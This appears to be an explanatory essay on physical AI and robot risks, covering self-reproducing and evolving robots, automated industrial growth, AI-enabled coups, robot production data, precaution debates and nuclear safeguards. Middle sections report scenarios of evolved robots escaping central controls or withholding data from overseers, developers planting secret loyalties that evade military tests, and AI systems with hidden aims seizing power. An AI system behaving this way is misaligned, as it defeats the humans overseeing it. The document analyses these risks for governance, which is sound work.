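People worry about self-reproduction because repeated doubling quickly produces enormous numbers. If a population starts with $N_0$ robots and doubles every $T$ months, its size after $t$ months is

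$$N = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

Suppose 10 robots can each build one copy of themselves a month, and every copy can do the same, so $T$ is one month. After a year there are about 41,000 robots, and after two, about 168 million.

Now suppose every copy needs a set of motors, chips and batteries from a factory. If a warehouse holds 5,000 sets and nobody refills it, growth stops in the ninth month. If a supplier sells the robots up to 1,000 sets a month, the population keeps growing but no longer doubles.

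| Time | Unlimited parts | At most 1,000 sets a month | 5,000 sets in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 12 months | 40,960 | 6,280 | 5,010 |
| 24 months | 168 million | 18,280 | 5,010 |

The table assumes that robots never wear out. If each one lasts two years, 1,000 sets a month can sustain at most 24,000 robots, because at that point every new robot replaces a worn-out one.

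Runaway growth would therefore require robots that can mine the raw materials and make all their own parts. Until robots can do this, anyone able to cut off deliveries to them can stop the growth.

### What could go wrong if robots evolved

Eiben and colleagues are concerned about robots that both multiply and change from one generation to the next. They describe three risks:

- Multiplication: the population grows out of control and uses up space, energy or raw materials, much as locusts strip a field.
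- Maladaptation: robots evolve harmful ways of doing a useful task. They might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber, and in the extreme case harm people who got in the way.
- Domination: robots become superior to people in intellect, strength or emotional stability and begin to arrange human life, as a parent does for a child. They might not hurt anyone physically, but people would lose some of their autonomy.

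They argue that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, because robots have bodies and many simple ones could cooperate, as ants and wasps do. This is a good reply to the view that only a superintelligent machine could be dangerous.

The argument is weaker for multiplication. A locust can multiply without understanding anything because its body makes new locusts from the leaves it eats. A robot's parts come from an industry that takes great human skill to run, and a robot as clever as an ant could not run a chip plant. Robots with animal-level intelligence could do local damage, but they probably couldn't multiply for long unless people supplied them.

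Maladaptation is the most believable of the three risks because it requires neither great intelligence nor huge numbers of robots. Learned controllers already have a similar problem when training rewards only finishing the task.

Eiben and colleagues propose three controls. The first is to let robots reproduce only in central facilities, where staff could count them, cap daily production, test each new robot before releasing it, and halt everything with a kill switch. The second is to use simulations to predict how the robots will evolve. The third is to build in values that, for example, discourage robots from reproducing outside the facilities.

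They admit that all of these safeguards could fail, because a process that keeps changing the robots can also change whatever keeps them under control. They consider it very unlikely, but conceivable, that robots would find a way to reproduce elsewhere, which people could guard against by controlling the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs. They think a more realistic risk is that robots would stop sharing data about what they do. A compulsory recorder, like an aircraft's black box, could partly prevent this.

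Current methods cannot predict how real robots will evolve, although Eiben and colleagues point out that predictions can be useful without being exact, as weather forecasts are. Values built into the robots could disappear over the generations, so staff would have to check for them in every new robot.

The staff might also become fond of robots that evolved big eyes or "lovely" sounds, give them extra energy and hesitate to switch them off. Evolution would then favour those features. Some people might see evolved robots as a form of life and object to the kill switch on moral grounds.

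Central control looks stronger today than these admissions suggest, because robots depend on motors, chips and batteries that they cannot make. In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously within a decade. Half of that decade has passed, and the Truss Links still needed an operator.

### An industry that runs itself

Robots could also become very numerous without copying themselves one by one, if automated factories, mines and power stations produced them. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes this argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He concedes that current systems are not close to it.

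Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He adds that the robots would be cheap. If a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaced labour costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This excludes electricity, computing and repairs, but even if they doubled the cost, the robot would still pay for itself quickly.

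Most of the growth would come from reinvestment. Today, extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also build their own robot workers, a country could put far more of its output into building more factories.

Binder uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each one holds, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest possible rate. Binder finds that such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Growth would be slower at first, and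 electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

Some people expect much faster growth. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week. In the three phases they describe, people first work under AI direction, then machines replicate autonomously, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. Weekly doubling could not last long, because a year of it would multiply output about 4.5 quadrillion times, and the economy would run out of materials long before that.

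Binder is concerned about what people would do with such an industry, even if no robot malfunctioned. A country with few inhabitants could build more weapons than a much larger rival, and if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Governments would also depend less on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which could make rulers as unaccountable as those of some oil states. Binder does not regard these outcomes as inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals.

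His estimate is useful because it assumes no new technology beyond AGI, but it depends mostly on the assumption of AGI itself. The tables show how fast an economy could grow if machines did every job, but provide no evidence that machines will soon be able to do so.

### Seizing power with robot forces

Anyone who wants to stage a military coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part, and soldiers in established democracies almost never do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out four ways in which autonomous robots could remove this obstacle:

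- A head of state gets the army to buy robots that put the leader's orders above the law.
- A developer builds in a secret loyalty that the army's tests fail to detect.
- An attacker hacks many military robots at once, which is easier if they share a security flaw, as several Unitree models did in 2025.
- A company or an official secretly builds a private force in automated factories.

Apart from the secret build-up, these routes work only after an army has deployed enough autonomous robots to replace many of its soldiers, and no army has done this. Forethought also acknowledges that the risks depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

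Forethought warns that people might stage a coup using AI systems that have hidden aims of their own, and then lose power to those systems.

A coup can succeed with a small force. Forethought cites one in Gabon that succeeded with 150 soldiers, one in Dahomey (now Benin) with 60 and one in Ghana with 10. These small groups won because the rest of the army did not intervene, whether from fear of bloodshed, political pressure or confusion about what was happening. Soldiers might be more willing to fire on machines than on fellow soldiers, so a robot force would probably need either to be much larger than these groups or to paralyse the forces that could stop it, for example by hacking them.

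### How many robots there are

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates world robot production. Its doubling times describe the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
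| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

There are already enough humanoid robots for a coup, but they couldn't do the soldiers' job. In 2025, factories made over a hundred times as many humanoids as there were soldiers in the Gabon coup. However, Denain and Rivière note that most current humanoids can't do much useful work, and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing.

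Robot-run industry would need far more robots. American manufacturing employs nearly 13 million people, and building one humanoid for each of them would take about 800 years at the 2025 rate. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots, though not necessarily humanoids, within a few years of AGI.

Extending the six-month doubling time would give about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative because the trend starts from such a small number. They also looked at past surges in demand, such as the Second World War, when the annual growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

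They then estimated how many humanoids factories could be making each year by the end of 2030 if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. At 10 million a year, it would take about 15 months to build as many robots as there are American manufacturing workers. The estimates assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, so they describe the beginning of an industrial explosion better than its later stages.

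### What sceptics reply

One objection is that robots are too clumsy to run an industry. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoids will not become dexterous by learning mainly from videos of people, because video does not record what hands feel. Binder replies that people with simple hook prostheses farm and weld, and that engineers can redesign factories for machines without fingers. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Brooks's objection is a good reason to expect delays, but it is less reassuring about a coup, because armed drones do not need hands.

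Energy limits a single robot more than a fleet. Unitree's G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a charge, so robot soldiers would need chargers that their opponents could cut off. But 10 million humanoids each using 500 watts around the clock would need only about 1 percent of the electricity the United States generates. The factories, mines and data centres supporting them would use much more, which is one reason Binder expects a slow start.

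Maintenance may be harder to automate than production, because every breakdown is different. Robots also have to be replaced. If a humanoid in constant use lasted three years, a fleet of 10 million would need 3.3 million replacements a year, slightly more than the production Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Binder's calculation allows for worn-out equipment, and he finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth. But his tables describe an economy in which people did the repairs, and nobody yet knows how long humanoids will last in continuous work.

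The strongest evidence is about supply chains. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so that is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

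These limits will rise, because reducers don't have to be made as precisely as computer chips. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Supply chains are therefore likely to delay a robot-run industry by years, but they are not a permanent barrier.

Robots may also make a secret army easier to detect, depending on the kind of robot. Ten thousand humanoids would have been more than half of the world's production in 2025, and suppliers would almost certainly have noticed the order. Ten thousand drones would have been less than a thousandth of that year's drone production.

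## If the risk today is small, why prepare now?

Autonomous robots have caused relatively few serious injuries so far, so the case for preparing now depends on what later robots may do. It runs as follows:

1. Autonomous robots do limited harm today.
2. They are becoming more capable and more numerous.
3. Some of the harm that later robots could do would be grave or irreversible.
4. Rules take years to make, and they are harder to make once people depend on a technology.
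5. It is worth paying something now to reduce the chance of grave harm later.

Therefore, governments and researchers should start preparing now.

Evidence can confirm or refute the statements about present harm, growth and the pace of rule-making. The last statement is a value judgement that advocates often leave out, although the conclusion does not follow without it. The statement about grave harm is partly factual and partly a judgement. Whether a hacked fleet of household robots could kill a hundred people is a factual question, but facts alone cannot settle whether that would be worse than ten thousand broken wrists.

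The evidence that robots cause limited harm is good for factory arms but still thin for humanoids. The growth of humanoid production is easier to show. Frey and colleagues report that the cheapest humanoids cost $4,900 in 2025, and that many companies had begun mass production or planned to begin in 2026.

Rule-making is slow. The European Commission proposed a new Machinery Regulation in April 2021, the EU adopted it in June 2023, and most of it will apply from 20 January 2027 (Liu 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). If humanoid robot production kept doubling every six months, it would grow more than a hundredfold between June 2023 and January 2027.

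Eiben and colleagues argue for preparing early for robots that reproduce and evolve, because people who start thinking about the problems only when they arise will most probably be too late. But thinking early takes few resources, so this is a better argument for research than for restrictions.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known version of the claim about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can still control a technology early on, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

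Today, making a household robot lighter or giving it a wider base requires only a redesign, but nobody knows which of its dangers will matter most. In twenty years, accident statistics may show exactly what is wrong with it. By then, manufacturers may have equipped their factories to build one design, families may own millions of the robots, and care homes may have cut their night staff because robots do part of the work. All of them would have reasons to resist a rule that took the robots away.

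The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* applies the dilemma mainly to new technologies "with which there is little operational experience". That describes a household humanoid, but not a fenced welding arm, which factories have used for decades.

The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. One reason is that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine may emit a pollutant that regulators already understand, so they can limit emissions of it without first understanding the engine.

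Engineers can already measure the force with which a robot crushes or hits someone, and the force that breaks a finger is the same whether a fixed program or a learned model moves the arm. The article finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology's abilities are broad and poorly defined. Misuse depends on how people respond, and a general-purpose model that controls a robot has broad, poorly defined abilities. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for misuse and bad decisions than for crushing and hitting.

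Regulating a technology late can also work. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean them up, and regulation then more or less caught up. The article cautions that this approach succeeds only if the damage does not become irreversible in the meantime. A society can learn from individual robot accidents, terrible as each one is for the victim, but it might not get a second chance after a coup with robot soldiers.

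How hard it is to act late also depends on which part of the robot needs changing. A manufacturer can use one software update to lower the top speed of every robot it has sold, but it would have to physically modify each robot to add a lighter arm or a separate safety processor. Hardware decisions therefore deserve the earliest attention.

Collingridge thought control was still possible and proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. He recommended making choices that people can correct later, keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A care home that followed this advice might buy robots from several makers and keep enough staff to manage without any one maker's robots. It could then withdraw an unsafe model the same day.

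### When does early preparation pay?

Preparing now pays when

$$c < p \cdot H \cdot r$$

where

- $c$ is the cost of preparing, including the benefits people lose if useful robots reach them later or never;
- $p$ is the probability that the harm will occur without early preparation;
- $H$ is the size of the harm, in the same unit as $c$;
- $r$ is the share of the harm that only early preparation prevents.

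Suppose a government is considering a national register of robot accidents that would cost $20 million over ten years. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Officials think there is a 10 percent chance of a wave of robot injuries that would do $10 billion of harm. They expect the register to prevent 5 percent of that harm by revealing dangerous designs sooner. The expected benefit is then 0.1 × $10 billion × 0.05 = $50 million, so the register is worth its cost.

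Requiring a licence for every model of household robot might prevent 15 percent of the harm but cost $2 billion, mostly by delaying useful machines. The expected saving is only $150 million. Even if the harm were certain, licensing would save $1.5 billion, which is still less than its cost.

The result for the register depends heavily on $p$. If the probability were 1 percent, the register would save only $5 million and fail the test too. Nobody knows the real probability to within a factor of ten, so it helps to calculate the probability at which a measure breaks even, $c/(H \cdot r)$, which is 4 percent for the register. Officials may find it easier to agree on whether the risk is above or below 4 percent than on an exact figure. They would still have to express deaths and injuries in dollars, which is a value judgement.

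$r$ is easy to overestimate because it excludes any harm that a later rule could still prevent. Suppose requiring separate safety hardware in every robot would cost $300 million and prevent 40 percent of the harm if it started today. If the government could only act now or never, it should act, since the expected benefit is 0.1 × $10 billion × 0.4, or $400 million, which is more than the cost.

But it can usually wait, too. Suppose that in two years officials will know for certain whether the danger is real. Imposing the requirement then would prevent only 30 percent of the harm, because many unsafe robots would already be in people's homes. The table compares the choices in millions of dollars.

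| | Danger is real (10%) | Danger is not real (90%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4,000 − 300 = 3,700 | −300 | 100 |
| Wait, then act if necessary | 3,000 − 300 = 2,700 | 0 | 270 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting now is better than never acting, but waiting is better than both, because in nine cases out of ten the government never has to spend the money. In the rule, $r$ is only 10 percent, because a later start could prevent the other 30.

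A government that waits still pays $c$ if the danger turns out to be real. Taking this into account, acting now is better than waiting when

$$c(1-p) < p \cdot H \cdot r$$

For the safety hardware, $r$ must exceed 27 percent, so the government should act now only if a two-year delay would cut the preventable share from 40 percent to below 13. For a $20 million measure, $r$ needs to exceed only 1.8 percent. Cheap measures are therefore worth starting early even if delay would reduce their benefit only slightly, while expensive ones are worth rushing only if delay would remove most of their benefit. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, because a late start can do little about it.

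### What waiting requires

Waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The US census of workplace deaths long had no code for robots, so years of waiting produced no direct count of deaths involving them. A register of accidents collects such information, which gives officials a reason to wait before they adopt more expensive measures. It can also prevent some harm itself.

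Someone also has to act on the information. The European Environment Agency examined past environmental and health hazards and found that in many cases adequate information existed well before regulators took decisive action. Either it did not reach the right decision-makers early enough, or they discounted it. These cases may not be typical, since people are more likely to study warnings that came true than false alarms. But they show that a promise to act "when the evidence is in" is less reliable than assumed in the table.

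*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a related problem that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters identified in fisheries. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, so the fleet catches too many. Robot makers would have a similar interest in optimistic readings of unclear accident data.

The precautionary principle is a response to such delays. The version in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 states that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In a later volume of case studies, the European Environment Agency treats the principle as a legal and moral justification for acting sooner on early warnings. The principle does not specify which measure a government should choose. Because the Rio version calls for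 cost-effective measures, a government still has to compare $c$ with the harm prevented.

### Are the dangers too speculative?

Anyone can make an expensive measure pass the test by imagining a large enough $H$. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a related habit in *If and Then* (2007), an article about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. Writers of speculative arguments often start by saying that if a certain technology existed, it would create a certain problem, and end by assuming that the technology will arrive and that the problem needs attention now. In the decision rule, this amounts to setting $p$ to 1.

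Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. If philosophers and officials devote it to remote futures, they have less left for technologies that already exist.

The objection applies to some of the more extreme scenarios about robots. If a takeover by evolved robots requires four developments, and each has a 30 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is less than 1 percent. Each step may still sound believable when a writer describes it in detail. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy's fears about self-replicating technology, recalls that a Caltech physicist predicted household atomic power in 1940. Home reactors never arrived, so writing safety rules for them in the 1940s would have been wasted effort.

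Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied to this kind of criticism in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that if ethicists avoided everything speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance on new work, and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, however speculative or distant the problem. This fits the decision rule, in which a small $p$ can still matter if $H$ and $r$ are large enough.

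Roache is right that a low probability is not a reason to ignore a danger, but her answer only works if people estimate the probability honestly, and Nordmann complained that they often skip that step. They also have to show that thinking about a danger early would change anything. A column in The New World describes a thought experiment by researchers in Berlin, who ask readers to imagine that scientists had predicted the effects of social media before it existed. The column suggests that people might then have designed and regulated it differently. But they might instead have ignored the prediction, as officials ignored many of the warnings that the European Environment Agency collected.

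Much of the useful preparation in robotics addresses dangers that are already known. Humanoids have kicked children at shows, for example, so organisers have reason to put up solid barriers.

### The case for letting developers go ahead

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, rejects precaution as a starting point. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he warns that a society that bases its policy on worst-case scenarios will miss out on the best outcomes. He argues that developers should be free to experiment by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that governments should deal with problems if they arise. For most problems, he prefers remedies such as lawsuits, public education and social pressure, rather than requiring developers to get permission in advance.

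Driverless cars are good evidence for his view. If Waymo's crash figures are right, a cautious rule keeping its cars off the road would have led to hundreds of injuries. Nobody would have blamed the rule, because no one can identify the people a missing technology would have saved. This makes it easy to underestimate $c$.

Thierer's approach is weaker where a remedy would come too late. A lawsuit can compensate the family of a scalded child, and fear of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. But a court cannot undo an attack with a hundred armed machines, and the attackers may be impossible to find. Courts also need evidence of what a robot did, which may be missing unless the robot keeps a record. Even someone who accepts Thierer's default has reason to want recorders and accident reports.

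Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the urgency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but organisations take a long time to adopt them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather improve society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, which they call resilience, than take drastic steps to prevent it. They also doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on extreme outcomes, so they prefer policies that would help under many assumptions.

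Models have improved quickly since they wrote, but this does not refute their main claim, which is about how fast people put AI to use. The evidence from robotics is mixed. Production of humanoids is growing fast, but most buyers still want them for research or marketing. Liu worries about rapid deployment but concedes that certification, maintenance and changes to workplaces may slow it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have more time and waiting becomes more valuable. This weakens the case for licences and bans far more than the case for research and reporting. They also recommend funding research on AI's risks and monitoring its failures. Their doubts about probabilities are a good reason to use break-even figures, since a measure that breaks even at a probability of 1 percent is a safer choice than one that needs 50 percent.

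### Is the matter urgent?

Perlo and colleagues write of an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI. Their most useful argument for preparing now is that a sudden disaster, or a robot that attracts as much attention as ChatGPT did, could make the subject a top political priority before legislators have worked out any proposals. They might then write bad rules in a hurry, or start from nothing when they should be filling gaps in existing law. Drafting proposals in advance takes little work, and the drafts can be set aside if neither event happens.

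They also discuss reasons to be less worried. They think manufacturers might compete on safety, as Apple has competed on privacy, but suspect that commercial races will undermine safety. They also note that weak batteries and limited computing power give designers time, but suspect that research may remove these limits. Both predictions are plausible, but neither comes with a date, and a claim of urgency needs at least a rough one.

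Perlo and colleagues describe their recommendations as first steps with "minimal downside". This is fair for research and safety tests, but they also want governments to require certification before robots go into public use. Certification may be wise for some robots, but it would delay products and could shut out small companies that cannot afford the tests. They acknowledge a similar drawback elsewhere, warning that relying too strictly on product liability law could deter useful robots.

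Liu makes a bolder claim. He argues that the main risk of embodied AI is governance lag, which is the gap between the speed at which companies deploy robots and the speed at which public institutions can respond. He divides it into three parts:

- Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see where robots are in use and what effects they have.
- Institutional lag is the time between a confirmed signal and a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty or a formal review. A public statement does not count.
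- Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that have lost out.

Liu is mainly concerned with jobs. His example is a warehouse where robots take over tasks without anyone losing a job, so the change does not appear in employment statistics. Observational lag also applies to injuries: the press took nine months to report the museum accident in Xiangyang. Distributive lag is less relevant to safety, although an injured person may also wait a long time for compensation.

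The thesis is weakest in its use of the word "main". Liu calls the lag a "risk multiplier" because it determines whether governments can detect and reduce other harms before they become entrenched. He does not claim that it always does more direct harm than job losses. The lag therefore matters only if the other harms are substantial. If household robots turn out to cause only bruises, a ten-year lag in regulating them will do little damage. The thesis is not evidence that robots are dangerous, and Liu says that data on the deployment of robots with general-purpose models are still limited. His historical examples, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, concern economic upheaval, and he presents them as illustrations rather than predictions.

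His argument is more convincing as a reason to measure the three delays. A government would learn more about its readiness from knowing each delay in months than from a general warning that technology moves fast.

### Cheap steps and costly ones

Research, accident reporting and voluntary standards are the easiest steps to justify. They cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and a government can end a research programme or withdraw a reporting duty if the danger never appears. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor support several of these steps. Small trials of new rules are similarly easy to justify. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, recommends this kind of "experimental governance", in which officials, developers and the people affected work together from an early stage.

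Even these steps can have hidden drawbacks. A reporting duty that covers every robot vacuum cleaner would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. A standard that describes today's humanoids in too much detail could lock in a poor design, which would create the problem Collingridge hoped to avoid. Liu proposes that the burden on companies grow with the size and risk of a deployment, and that governments revise their thresholds as evidence comes in.

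Licensing and broad bans need much better evidence. They impose burdens whether or not the danger is real, and they can be hard to repeal. Companies that already hold a licence benefit when newcomers struggle to get one, so they have a reason to defend licensing even after it is no longer needed. The five statements at the start of the argument do not justify such measures for robots in general. A government would also need to show that the particular harm is likely enough, that the measure would prevent much of it, and that acting a few years later would be much less effective.

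Some bans, however, would cost businesses almost nothing today because they forbid something nobody does yet. One example is a ban on robots that make copies of themselves outside supervised facilities. If mining companies came to rely on such robots, the same ban would be expensive and the companies would fight it. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a good argument for restricting these robots early, even though the danger is remote. The wording would need care, because a law against robots that build robots could also close ordinary factories where robot arms assemble other robot arms.

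## How are nuclear technology and biotechnology governed?

The best-known case for treating robots like weapons of mass destruction is *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 2000 essay in Wired magazine by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (which in its most ambitious form would build machines out of individual molecules) because he expected the products of all three to copy themselves. He argued that, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control."

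Joy also thought these technologies would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires rare materials and, for years, required secret information. People could misuse the newer technologies with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. Governments had developed the bomb in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the newer technologies for sale, so an inspector would struggle to tell forbidden work from ordinary business.

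He proposed "relinquishment", which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He modeled this on the American decision to give up biological weapons and the international convention that followed.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who worked at Xerox's research centre in California, replied to Bill Joy within weeks. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) noted that the home nuclear reactors once predicted had never arrived, and that protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties had greatly slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted them. They accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

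This is a good answer to the idea that nobody can control a technology once it exists. Their reassurance about robots is less convincing now, because it rested partly on the claim that robots could not learn in any significant way. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a later version, accepts that self-replication poses a profound challenge. Their history of nuclear power also supports having rules, since regulators and treaties helped slow it.

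Joy's claim about materials does not fit today's robots, which cannot make their own motors or chips. It fits biology better, and the difference explains much of how governments control nuclear technology and biotechnology.

### Licensing a nuclear plant

National regulators deal mainly with accidents. In the United States, a company that wants to build a nuclear power plant applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with an analysis of what could fail, how the plant would respond and how much radiation could escape. NRC engineers check the analysis, and people the plant would affect can ask for a hearing. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the agency can renew it for 20 years at a time. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant and can order a reactor to shut down.

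The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is evidence that such requirements work. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the thick concrete containment building required by American rules held back nearly all the radioactive material. Most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building.

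Licensing failed at Fukushima in Japan. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company had prepared the plant for only 5.7. TEPCO did not build higher defences, and the regulator did not require it to. In March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. An inquiry by the Japanese parliament called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

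Licensing of this kind is practical because nuclear plants are few, large and fixed in place. The United States has roughly a hundred power reactors, so the NRC can know each one well. The Fukushima accident shows that the regulator must also be independent enough to refuse the companies it regulates.

### The bargain in the treaty

A safe, licensed plant could still supply material for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, addresses this danger. It recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

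India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA checks only particular facilities and materials in these three countries. The treaty's terms are also unequal. The five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections under voluntary agreements, and only at selected facilities.

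### How inspectors count plutonium

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive (IAEA, 2022). For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, it is 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium and 75 in low-enriched uranium, because low-enriched uranium needs more processing before anyone can use it in a bomb. People often mistake these figures for the minimum needed for a bomb, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

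Nuclear accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking. The operator measures everything that enters and leaves the plant and periodically counts what is there. The difference between the books and the count is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + R - S) - E$$

where $B$ is the stock at the beginning of the period, $R$ is what the plant received or produced, $S$ is what it shipped out, and $E$ is the stock measured at the end.

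Suppose a plant starts with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100. Its records show 320 kilograms, but a physical count shows 317, so 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. That is less than a significant quantity, but the same shortfall in three consecutive periods would total 9 kilograms. Inspectors therefore check the running total as well as each period's result.

Inspectors also have to check that the operator reported its count honestly, and the amount of checking depends on the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If the plutonium is in 200 identical containers of 2 kilograms each, a thief would have to empty at least four to get that much. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the four, inspectors need to test about 105 containers chosen at random. Between visits, cameras record movements, and seals on the containers show whether anyone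 has opened them.

The method is weakest at very large plants, because measurement error grows with the amount of material handled. A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. With a typical measurement error of 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency would need an error below about 2.4 kilograms to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 8 kilograms were missing, with false alarms only 5 percent of the time. It therefore has to take stock more often at such plants and rely heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

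In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency caught North Korea in a false declaration. The government claimed to have separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency could only report this to governments. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

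The inspections themselves failed in Iraq. In the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at the same site they had been visiting. Accurate accounts of declared material are not evidence that a country has no undeclared material. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples.

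Inspection also depends on access. In June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contained more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. By November, the agency could no longer verify where the material was.

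Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and high costs also discouraged countries from building them. Nuclear controls work because bomb material is scarce, hard to make without a large industrial plant, and easy to detect by its radiation.

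### Asilomar and the local committee

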